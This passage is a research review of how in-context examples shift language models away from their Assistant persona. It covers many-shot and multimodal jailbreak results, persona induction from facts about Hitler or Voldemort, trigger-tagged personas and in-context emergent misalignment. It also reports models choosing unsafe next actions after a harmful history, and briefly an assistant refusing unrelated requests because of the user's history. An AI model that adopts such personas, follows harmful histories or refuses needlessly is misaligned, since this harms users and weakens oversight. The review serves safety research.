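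Showing all the flips in one message instead of one per turn visibly changed the smaller models' predictions and had less effect on the larger models' predictions. Under Bayes' rule, the format should make no difference, since the flips are the same.

In a second task, the model read 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, with the films' names removed. It had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Scores ranged from 0, for perfect agreement with the Bayesian answer, to 100, for the greatest possible disagreement. Meta's largest Llama model was closer to the Bayesian answer than the smallest when identifying the type (45 versus 61), but further from it when predicting the rating (53 versus 28). Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian reference had fuller information about each type than the models did, but that does not explain why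 the largest model did better on one measure and worse on the other.

This matters for personas because a model has to both recognize the character that the context suggests and write what that character would write. A model that is good at the first step could still be poor at the second. However, *BayesBench* tests beliefs about coins and other people, and a model may treat evidence about its own role differently.

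Two further tasks were closer to ordinary chats. In one, which used 100 Reddit posts, models judged whether the poster was at fault in a dispute. They either only read the facts or advised a simulated version of the poster, who revealed the same facts over several messages. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were advising. This bias was strongest early on, and in the larger models it shrank as clearer evidence arrived.

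The author's tone (neutral, apologetic or defensive) made no significant difference to the final verdict, but it did affect the replies. A separate model judged that the facts so far did not justify 72% of the supportive behaviour towards defensive authors, compared with 56% for apologetic ones. A correct updating rule would not produce this bias. The models' own replies, which remained in the context, may have contributed to it.

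The other task was medical triage, in which simulated patients exaggerated, minimized or accurately reported their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but they still struggled to judge how urgent the case was. Even with accurate patients, models misclassified between 54% and 95% of the cases labelled "urgent", often as emergencies. Larger models pushed moderate cases to the extremes in this task, whereas in the coin task they moved too far towards certainty.

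Large models could overreact to evidence about their role, as they do to coin flips. They would then reach the transition point after fewer examples than a correct Bayesian reasoner with the same prior. Fitting the formula to their behavior would give a higher γ, so a good fit would not rule out this error.

### The objection that models only look Bayesian

The formula closely fits the average behaviour of models, but many processes could produce the same average. Bigelow and colleagues sampled 100 sequences of examples for each number of shots and fitted four adjustable numbers to the averages. If the model's belief switched abruptly in every sequence, after 10 shots in some and after 60 in others, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

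Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge their formula describes averages better than individual cases. They compare this to people, whose individual judgements can be poor even when the average of many is close to optimal.

Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents like those of Xie and colleagues, and found that their Bayesian law, two power laws and a logistic curve all fit the complete data almost equally well. The Bayesian law was the most accurate when the researchers fitted all four to only the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the better power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve.

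Predicting unseen data is a stricter test than describing known data, and this counts in favour of the Bayesian form. Whether the model computes anything like a belief may not matter for forecasting when a persona will change. It matters more for preventing the change, because a method that relies on altering the belief can only work if the model has one.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule when asked. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models the exact probabilities of different test results, and asked for the probability of each family after every experiment. Without written reasoning, the models' answers soon diverged from the correct ones. With written reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task.

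This doesn't settle what happens in a chat, because a model that can work through the arithmetic in writing may not do so when it takes on a new persona. A model may also state the wrong probabilities but still predict text as if it had the right ones.

Measurements of a model's activations give more direct evidence. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) first found a direction in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for each of three personas: a psychopath, someone interested in science and an agreeable person. They then gave the model lists of new first-person statements, each list from one persona, and measured how much of each direction was present in the activations as the list grew.

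For the psychopath, the share was 0.33 with no statements, because the method divides the total equally among three possibilities. It rose to 0.40 after one statement, 0.50 after four, 0.60 after 16, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128. When the researchers used Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no format with five personas, this internal measure correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers.

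The belief in the formula appears to correspond to something in the network that grows with the evidence and changes along with behaviour. Yan and colleagues trained small models for which they could calculate the correct posterior, and found that the internal shares followed it closely. Changing the shares also changed the predictions as expected. They have not tested the effect of changing the shares for personas in Llama, and they describe their evidence there as qualitative and observational.

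In their lists of 32 statements that mixed the psychopath with the science enthusiast, the psychopath's share rose almost linearly with the fraction of psychopathic statements. This fits a graded belief, but a network that only averaged the statements would produce the same line.

The most serious form of the objection concerns how firmly a model holds a belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, note that one head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more than the second. They gave nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters the same 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a one-line summary of the counts. After adding new tosses, they calculated how many tosses each model's old belief was equivalent to. The right answer was 64 in both cases. Beliefs based on the full record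 were equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model, and those based on the summary to between 9 and 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Li and colleagues also used steering to give models the same answer that a long record of coin tosses would produce. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses undid the steered answer, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, equal shifts in log-odds have the same effect whether they come from steering or from conversation. The coin experiment suggests that new evidence can undo a steered belief much more easily than one based on text in the context, though nobody has yet repeated the experiment with personas.

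The proposed explanation is that a model keeps an answer without the evidence for it, and recalculates how much weight to give that answer each time it rereads the text. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If personas behave in the same way, replacing a long chat with a summary could leave the model's next reply unchanged but make the persona much easier or harder to change afterwards.

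## What the many-shot experiments found

In a many-shot experiment, researchers write a series of short exchanges, place them in the context as if they had already happened, and ask the model a new question. They repeat the test with more or fewer exchanges and record how the answers change. The number of exchanges needed to change the answers gives a rough idea of how strongly the model favoured the Assistant persona at the start.

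### The first measurements

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of an assistant complying with requests it should have refused. Developers had recently made context windows large enough to hold hundreds of such examples. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to comply with such requests.

The effect followed the kind of power law that Bigelow and colleagues later built into their formula. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, notes that models often learn from harmless examples in the same way. This suggests that the unsafe examples work through ordinary in-context learning rather than a special flaw in the safety training. Further training against such prompts raised the number of shots needed but left the scaling law unchanged. Claude 2.0 dates from 2023, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

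### Restoring what post-training suppressed

Whether examples can bring back a behaviour depends on whether post-training only lowered its prior or also erased the knowledge behind it. Arora and colleagues tested this on their small models, trained on equal shares of text from five artificial processes. They then trained the models further on text from only one process, and put examples from each of the five in the context to see how well the models could still continue them.

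Small amounts of further training sharply lowered the priors for the other four processes but barely changed what the models knew about them. After a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the preferred process. Larger models needed more training to reach that point. With enough training, all the models also became worse at continuing the other four processes, so post-training can do more than change a prior. A second training method, which used pairs of preferred and rejected text, affected the models' knowledge of all five processes and even made them worse at the preferred one.

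Arora and colleagues then tested seven post-trained models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests, with enough examples to fill each model's context window. The researchers discarded results from the last tenth of the window because many models performed worse there, which suggests that length itself can reduce performance.

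For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues also compared the post-trained model with the pretrained one. Post-training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour on the harmful requests and all three questionnaires, but with enough examples the posterior levelled off near its maximum in both versions. They conclude that post-training changed how likely the model was to select the unsafe behaviour, but not its ability to produce it.

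These priors and posteriors are estimates from a fitted curve. As with the artificial documents, curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well. Across the seven models, the typical error was 16.3% of the average observed probability for the Bayesian law and 16.0% for a logistic curve. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29% for Gemma 2B. Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training may have failed to remove the behaviour because developers used so little computation for it compared with pretraining. If so, the result may not hold for newer models with much more post-training.

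### Persona questionnaires

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on five personas that post-training makes unlikely: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which it would answer "Yes" and half "No", so a model could not imitate it by always answering "Yes". The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model.

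The experiments used up to 128 examples and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, the main test case, the probability of the persona's answer followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The correlation between the formula's predictions and Llama's behaviour on held-out data was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the transition points, it was 0.97.

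Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and predicted the held-out results at others, using the same model and persona. The test therefore does not show that values fitted to one persona can predict how a model will respond to another. They also chose personas that models pick up quickly, so that 128 examples would cover the whole curve.

The researchers found a similar curve in a task that involved no persona. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the researchers had swapped the labels, so it had to learn from the examples what each label now meant. A good fit to the formula therefore suggests that a model accumulates evidence, but it does not show that the model is inferring a character. Showing that would require the examples to change the model's answers to quite different questions.

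### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Berczi, Kim and colleagues ran such a test in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), using facts about Adolf Hitler from *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, an earlier study in which training models on narrow data changed their behaviour broadly. They wanted to know whether putting facts in the context could have the same effect without training.

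Each example was a question with a first-person answer about a biographical detail, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, a daily habit or a taste in music. The facts contained no ethical or political statements, and no single fact identified the speaker. After a given number of facts, the researchers asked one of ten questions, each in a separate conversation. They asked each question 20 times. Five questions were about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth. The other five were open, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Another model judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the open answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

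In Llama 3.3 70B, half of the identity answers matched Hitler after about six facts, and nearly all did by 15. The alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, though Berczi and colleagues also report a lower score of 20 to 30 for contexts with 32 facts. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share of identity answers matching Hitler levelled off at around 90%, but alignment fell only to between 70 and 80, so the model took on much less of his outlook than Llama did.

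The five open questions were well suited to revealing a dictator. On a broader set of 38 questions, which included science, daily life, and AI and society, Llama's score fell from about 91 to about 74. On those that researchers use to test for emergent misalignment, it fell to about 68. Many answers hardly changed, particularly those about AI and society. The inferred character therefore affected answers well beyond biography, but it changed the model less overall than the fall of almost 40 points on the five open questions suggests.

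The experiment also worked on Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, though GPT-OSS was the most resistant. After 32 examples, facts about the US presidents Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt produced president-related answers 40% to 60% of the time. Another test used the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the context placed the conversation in 1984, a single example led GPT-4.1 to give evil answers about 44% of the time, and the share levelled off at 70% to 79% with more examples. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples.

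GPT-4.1 was therefore harder to turn into Hitler than Llama was, but easier to turn into the Terminator. How firmly a model holds to the Assistant persona depends on which other persona it is being pushed toward, so no single number can describe it.

Three other datasets from the earlier study, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues think this is because no well-known character is associated with such lists. This fits the theory that a context can only select from what a model has already learned. It fits less well with their broader claim that training and context act on the same underlying belief, since these datasets were designed to change models through training.

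### Tagged facts and counter-evidence

Berczi and colleagues next mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of exchanges in which the speaker said it was an AI. They put a marker at the beginning and end of each Hitler example and left the AI examples unmarked. When the test question carried the same markers, nearly all of Llama's identity answers matched Hitler. Without the markers, its answers stayed closer to the Assistant's. Marking the AI examples instead reversed the pattern.

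In the simplest version of the formula, equal numbers of opposing examples cancel out, so the model should have remained the Assistant in both cases. Instead, it learned to associate each format with a different speaker. A model in a long chat might similarly keep to the Assistant persona for one kind of message and answer another kind as someone else, and a safety test that used only the first kind would miss the problem.

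The researchers also tried to reverse a persona established through training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler for five passes, saving a copy of the model after each one. They then added examples of ordinary AI answers to the context, such as a reply that the AI did not wear glasses because it had no physical form.

| Copy of the model | Identity answers matching Hitler before counter-evidence | Share of the lost alignment that counter-evidence restored |
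|---|---|---|
| After two passes | 71% | 68% |
| After five passes | 99% | 14% |

This is what we would expect if training moves the prior further towards Hitler each time. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prior eventually becomes so concentrated that context can no longer shift it, but the formula predicts that more examples would still shift it.

The first few AI answers sometimes had the opposite effect. In the copies saved after one and two passes, adding four or eight AI answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format initially triggered the Hitler persona because it resembled the training data, and that the content of the answers outweighed the format as more were added. If so, a short reminder that the model is an AI could backfire when it resembles the text that established the other persona.

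They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona only when a question had the markers. AI answers with the markers reduced its identification with Hitler from 60% to zero, while AI answers without them raised it to 72%. The researchers conclude that the model kept separate beliefs for marked and unmarked text. Fully separate beliefs would explain why the unmarked answers did not reduce the identification, but not why it rose. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, the rise could also be due to chance.

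### Did the model believe it was Hitler?

A reader commenting on *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reported trying to replicate the experiment by sending 15 facts to Llama 3.3 70B in a single message. In one answer, the model wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's biography. In another, it discussed the views such a person probably held. The authors replied that they had seen the same thing, and that adopting a persona from examples in the context is "largely role-play". They still considered this a form of persona selection, because many models also take on the character's typical behaviour.

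Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for signs of the difference inside the model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical facts about each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate whether the model represented a statement as true. The test statements included falsehoods the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and falsehoods the persona would have rejected.

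The facts raised the scores of the persona's own false beliefs relative to other false statements on the same subjects, but the two groups' scores stayed close. Neither neutral facts of the same length nor facts shuffled from other personas produced this effect, so length alone cannot explain it. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the examples changed what the model said but barely changed its representation of the truth. But probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, so this is indirect evidence about what the model believes.

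Training that causes emergent misalignment had a larger effect. It raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training the model to play a historical character raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

Role-play can still cause harm, since a user gets the same bad advice whether or not the model represents it as true. Whether the change is role-play matters more for predicting when it will happen. A neat list of biographical questions suggests a guessing game, and a cooperative assistant might join in. A user who is upset about a divorce has not proposed a game, so the model would have to infer the new character from other signs.

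### Predicting results in advance

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (September 2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the same idea to models that accept both text and images. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that each example in the context shifts the odds between the two. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both the examples and the test requests had been altered to weaken refusals, so these were tests of deliberate attacks.

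The table shows how often three of the models gave a prohibited answer in the text-only tests.

| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

These figures favour the assumption that later examples count for less, which Bigelow and colleagues make. Arora and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead assume that evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples. In log-odds, the first four examples added about 1.2 for GPT-5.4, while the next eight together added only about 0.8. In all seven models, the first four examples had more effect per example, on average, than the next eight.

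Benign examples can do little to offset harmful ones. With four harmful and four benign examples, GPT-5.4 gave prohibited answers 28.6% of the time, almost the same as with the four harmful examples alone. In the other six models, adding the benign examples lowered the rate by between 2 and 8 percentage points. If harmful and benign examples had equal weight, the rate should have returned to its level with no examples, which was 10.8% for GPT-5.4. This may be because a normal answer to a harmless question is almost as likely in the harmful mode as in the safe one, so it gives little information about which mode the model is in, while a refusal would give more.

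Zhang and colleagues then tested whether their account could predict results they had not used to build it. They fitted a logistic curve to some of their measurements, using the number of harmful examples, their share of the context, the strength of the alterations and the number of subjects covered. On the remaining measurements, the curve's average error was 3.07 percentage points, and its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 3.54 points. Repeated runs of the same test typically varied by 1 to 3 points, so the predictions were nearly as accurate as the data allowed.

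This is a useful forecasting result but weaker evidence for Bayesian inference. The held-out measurements came from the same set of experiments, so the curve mostly interpolated between known results. Most of the rates also lay between 10% and 75%, where a logistic curve is almost straight, so a much simpler formula might have predicted them about as well.

### Choosing text by its effect on the posterior

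If a model's behaviour depends on its posterior, researchers should be able to find text that triggers an unwanted behaviour by calculating which text would shift the posterior towards it. Developers could use this to find problems before releasing a model. Baker, Pathak and colleagues tested the idea in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (July 2026), using very small models that read and write only two symbols. They trained the models on sequences from randomly chosen sources, such as biased coins, so that the best way to predict the next symbol was to infer the source.

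The researchers first had each model generate thousands of sequences from an empty context, which revealed the possible sources and the probability the model assigned to each. Without running the model again, they then calculated which prompt would favour the sources most likely to produce a chosen kind of output. For comparison, they used a standard search method that repeatedly runs the model and adjusts the prompt.

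Neither approach was better overall. In one task, the goal was to make the model write balanced brackets, with one symbol as the opening bracket and the other as the closing one. The best version of the new method found the optimal prompt in every run when prompts were six symbols long, but with 50-symbol prompts it produced balanced brackets only about 2% of the time, compared with 61% for the standard search.

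The successes show that a posterior can be a practical guide to a model's behaviour when the model was trained to have one. Baker and colleagues say that real-world language models fit this description "at best loosely", and they did not test any. Their method also needs a mathematical description of every possible source, and none exists for the characters in a chat model.

### How close the experiments come to a real chat

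In these experiments, researchers write the assistant's replies, so the experiments measure how a model behaves once its context already contains many replies in another character's voice. In a real chat, the model would have to write those replies itself, starting when the Assistant persona is strongest. A model that changes after six scripted facts might never write the first out-of-character reply on its own.

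Most of the scripts are also one-sided and repetitive. A real conversation about a failing business might include a joke, a spreadsheet formula, a complaint about a partner and a request for legal advice. Some of those turns fit the Assistant well, and others are equally likely under several personas. Each turn would probably give less evidence than a fact chosen to identify Hitler. But varied turns overlap less than near-identical questions, so less of their evidence might be redundant. Zhang and colleagues found that the same number of harmful examples had more effect when they covered more subjects.

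They also spread their examples over several turns of dialogue with Qwen3-VL-8B. The rate of prohibited answers still rose with the number of examples, although with four or eight examples it was 2 to 7 percentage points lower than when they were all given at once. So the effect does not depend on a single prompt. But the researchers still wrote the examples, and the simulated user was trying to obtain prohibited answers.

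The evidence from recent models is uneven. Bigelow and colleagues tested 2024 models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the newest models in the Hitler experiments date from 2025. Tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from 2026, show that accumulated examples can still make a recent model less safe, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Every question in these tests requested prohibited content, so they do not show whether a recent model would adopt a whole character from a few harmless facts.

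## Which text counts as evidence about the model itself

In the many-shot experiments, most of the examples were replies attributed to the model. An ordinary context also contains the user's messages, attached documents and search results, and not all of this text should affect the persona equally. A model that reads a swindler's emails for a fraud investigator should not start acting like a swindler. Bigelow and colleagues' formula depends on the number of shots, but it does not specify which kinds of text count as a shot.

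### The world, the user, the task and the speaker

A passage can be evidence about four things: the world it describes, the user, the task the user wants done, and the speaker whose lines the model is writing. Only evidence about the speaker bears directly on the persona. If the context contains bad advice, such as "Borrow all you can and put it into one stock," what the model can infer from it depends on where it appears.

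| Where the advice appears | The world | The user | The task | The speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached document | Someone gives this advice | May be thinking of borrowing | Probably to summarize or check the document | Almost nothing |
| User's message | Very little | Believes the advice or is tempted by it | To react, perhaps to encourage | Very little |
| Earlier assistant reply | Very little | Read the advice and kept talking | Perhaps to produce more advice like it | Gives reckless advice |

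Reckless advice in a document the user attached is not evidence about whether the model is playing a cautious or a reckless adviser, because the user would have attached the document either way. The same advice in the model's own reply is strong evidence of a reckless adviser, because a reckless adviser is much more likely than a cautious one to write it.

A model's conclusions about the task and about the speaker are the hardest to tell apart, because either can lead to the same next line. A model may give more reckless advice because it has taken on a reckless character, or because it has concluded that the user wants more text of the same kind. These explanations predict different behavior when the subject changes. A reckless character should also give reckless advice about ladders and medicines, whereas an assistant that was completing a pattern should stop when the pattern no longer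 applies.

Evidence about the user can also change a model's behaviour. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a user who asked for one more image and called it the final attempt. The assistant refused, listed the pictures the user had requested that day and called the requests procrastination. Another system cited a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly when it refused an unrelated technical request. These accounts cannot prove that the history caused the refusals, but they are consistent with a model that has drawn conclusions about the user and is still playing the Assistant, though an overbearing version of it.

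However, a model's predictions about the user can depend partly on the character it has learned to play. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the coin-flip test from *The persona selection model* on open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B gave the outcome that led to the harmless task a probability of about 54%. After training on reckless sports or financial advice, it gave that outcome only 42% to 43%, although the user messages in the training data were ordinary requests.

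By Bayes' rule, if a harmful message from the user is more probable when the assistant is misaligned, then such a message is evidence that the assistant is misaligned. Nguyen did not test this inference. If the figures for the trained model also held for a persona established by context, one harmful outcome would have a weight of about 0.2, less than a third of the weight of the joke in the earlier example.

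Labels that mark who wrote each passage do not fully prevent a model from misidentifying the author. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of who wrote a passage depends more on the passage's style than on its label, so the model might treat a document written like an assistant's reply as one.

### The same bad advice in different formats

In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that a few narrow examples of bad behaviour in the context can cause emergent misalignment, which researchers had first seen after training. They explained this as a conflict between safety and the tendency to follow the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

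Experiments of this kind usually presented the harmful answers as a series of questions and responses, with an empty space for the next response, so the model both read harmful text and was invited to write more of it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the harmful text from the invitation to continue it. They took eight answers that gave risky financial advice, or eight that encouraged dangerous sports, and presented the same answers either as demonstrations or as excerpts from documents. They then asked 64 other questions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated the test with ten different sets of answers. Another model judged the responses and counted one as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

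After the demonstrations, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned in the financial version and 32.3% in the sports version, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% after the documents. The gaps were almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Human raters who did not know which format had produced each answer found similar gaps.

One question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After the document version, it suggested learning a few useful phrases and gradually getting to know people.

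Liu and colleagues next presented one set of financial answers in several formats to find out which feature mattered.

| Format of the eight financial answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Demonstrations with a space for the next response | 37.5% |
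| Log of an assistant's replies, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. Misalignment depended on whether the context presented the advice as something to continue. The content also mattered. When the researchers replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length and told the model to imitate them, none of its answers were misaligned.

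The two rows with the log fit the persona account poorly. A log of what the assistant has already said should be the best evidence about the speaker, yet it had little effect until the researchers asked for more of the same. Documents are poor evidence about the speaker, but they had the largest effect when combined with that request.

Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful answers in genuine assistant turns, or in the output of a tool the model had apparently called, because a log pasted into a message is not a real chat history. Without an instruction to continue, the rate of misaligned answers was at most 4.8% in every case. With the instruction, Gemini's rate rose to between 45% and 52%, wherever the answers appeared. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 rose to 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers were in assistant turns, but stayed below 2% when they were in tool outputs.

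These tests of chat histories used a new set of 35 questions designed to bring out character traits. Demonstrations typed into a single message made 53% to 68% of Gemini's answers to these questions misaligned. Eight reckless replies in the assistant's own turns made 4.8% of answers misaligned for finance and 1.0% for sports. This gap is much easier to explain if the model was inferring its task than if it was inferring its character, because the typed list ends with a blank to fill in.

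Eight replies may have been too few, or the model may not have treated them as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gave each of five post-trained models its own replies and replies written by the others. Each model predicted the next word with more certainty in its own replies, even though all the replies appeared in the assistant's turn. Planted replies may therefore be weaker evidence about the speaker than replies the model wrote during the chat.

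### Models that did not follow the pattern

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents. With only 32 answers per condition, this check could have missed a rate of several per cent. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points in the financial version. Liu and colleagues also tested open-weight Qwen and Mistral models, some with up to 128 examples, and found no consistent gap. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

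Adding examples did not always make Gemini more misaligned. With financial demonstrations, 40.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned after two examples, 39.7% after eight, and 7.8% after 64, because the model refused more often. A formula in which each example adds evidence for the same persona cannot produce this fall. However, the test used only one set of examples, so the cause could be their number, their length or the particular examples added. A long run of reckless advice might also be evidence that the user is testing or attacking the model.

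Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same results, because a model that obeys a request to imitate a text will be harmful or safe depending on the text. They also found a direction in the activations of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, that distinguished the condition where it was asked to continue harmful text from the other conditions. Steering along this direction did not reliably change the model's answers, so the finding does not show what causes the behaviour.

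*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found a similar pattern when models chose actions. Each of 100 scenarios listed three harmful actions already taken, in areas such as healthcare and finance, and offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe step. When the system prompt also told them to stay consistent with the history, they chose an unsafe step in 96% and 91% of scenarios, respectively. With a harmless history, the same instruction led to unsafe choices at most 8% of the time in any of the 17 models tested.

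Smaller models from the same companies were much less affected. With the instruction, GPT-5.4 nano chose an unsafe step 7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 14% of the time. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models' skill at continuing from examples also makes them better at continuing a harmful course.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, choosing an unsafe step 76% of the time without any instruction to be consistent. The rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders, so the options' position in the list accounted for part of it. Still, a record of past actions may be enough to lead some models to choose unsafe steps, and an operator who tested only GPT-5.5 would not find this out.

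### Changed opinions or a changed character?

A model can also change during a conversation without taking on another persona. Geng and colleagues measured changes in two models' stated beliefs and behaviour. To measure stated beliefs, they asked each model to choose between opposing statements before and after it debated, read or did research. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task in which its choice of action, such as picking a vegan restaurant, implied a view. The table shows how often each model's position changed.

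| Activity | GPT-5, stated beliefs | GPT-5, behaviour | Grok 4, stated beliefs | Grok 4, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

The debate and persuasion tests used different questions from the reading and research tests, so not all the rows are directly comparable. Over ten rounds of persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing. A developer who only asked a model for its opinions could therefore miss some of the effect.

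Geng and colleagues did not assign the models any persona, and these figures can be explained without assuming that one appeared. A careful adviser who changes their mind after hearing a good argument is still the same adviser. An argument is mainly evidence about the world, and a model that could not respond to it would be less useful.

One of their tests suggests that something other than facts changed the model's stated beliefs. For each of ten political topics, the researchers replaced the most closely related sentences in the reading material with a placeholder. Grok 4's stated beliefs changed in 90% of cases after it read the complete conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% of cases when 10 to 200 of the most relevant sentences were missing. The researchers concluded that the overall framing mattered more than specific information.

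That would fit a model that had inferred a conservative speaker, but a book praising tradition and limited government also gives reasons for a view on gun control, even if it never mentions guns. The model could also have guessed the user's politics from the choice of reading and tailored its answers to match. To show a change of persona, researchers would need to find changes beyond the model's opinions, such as in its manner, honesty or caution on subjects the reading did not cover. Geng and colleagues asked the same questions before and after each activity, so their results cannot show whether such changes occurred.

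### Is the model only playing along?

The experiments with harmless biographical facts found effects on unrelated subjects, but a model that recognizes a guessing game may still be playing the Assistant, cooperating with a user who seems to want a particular character. In that case, the examples have changed only the task the model infers. Berczi and colleagues reply that such role-play is still persona selection, but their argument depends on the model adopting the character's typical behaviour along with its name.

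In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues examined how much of a character's behaviour a model adopts along with the name, in *Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas*. They gave each model 30 tests and calculated two scores from 0 to 1. Depth measures how fully the model speaks as the character and whether it stays in the role when asked to step out. Value drift measures how far its behaviour moves towards harm.

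Researchers compared several ways of turning GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. With 32 biographical examples in the context, depth was 0.48 and value drift was 0.09. Training on the biographical facts gave a depth of 0.72 and a value drift of 0.41, while a two-sentence system prompt gave 0.99 and 0.64. All three versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its context refused, while the one with the system prompt gave advice in character.

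The examples therefore gave GPT-4.1 a new name but few of the values that go with it, as the objection would predict. However, the scores were highest when the researchers explicitly asked the model to answer in character. When they dropped that request and shortened the system prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort", value drift fell from 0.64 to 0.18. A high score on these tests can therefore mean that a model is following a request thoroughly, and does not show that it has stopped role-playing.

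Asking a model whether it is playing a role does not reliably show whether it is, because the answer can depend on how the question is worded. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones in one group of tests, the share of answers that acknowledged role-play fell from 95% to 45%. Most of their scores are based on only eight answers per question.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec later tested nine personas and thirteen models. It took between three and ten biographical facts for half of the answers about identity to match the persona. Harmless characters caused almost no misalignment, but models given harmful ones expressed those characters' typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. So the views can follow from the biography, at least in some models, though a model that was only acting the part well would express them too.

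Challenging a model's claims may reveal more than asking about its identity. Sturgeon and colleagues had models assert something false and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play historical figures defended the figures' mistaken beliefs 14.2% of the time, and often backed down while staying in character. A version with emergent misalignment defended its false claims 56% of the time. Training had changed both versions, but researchers could use the same challenge on a model that had changed during a chat.

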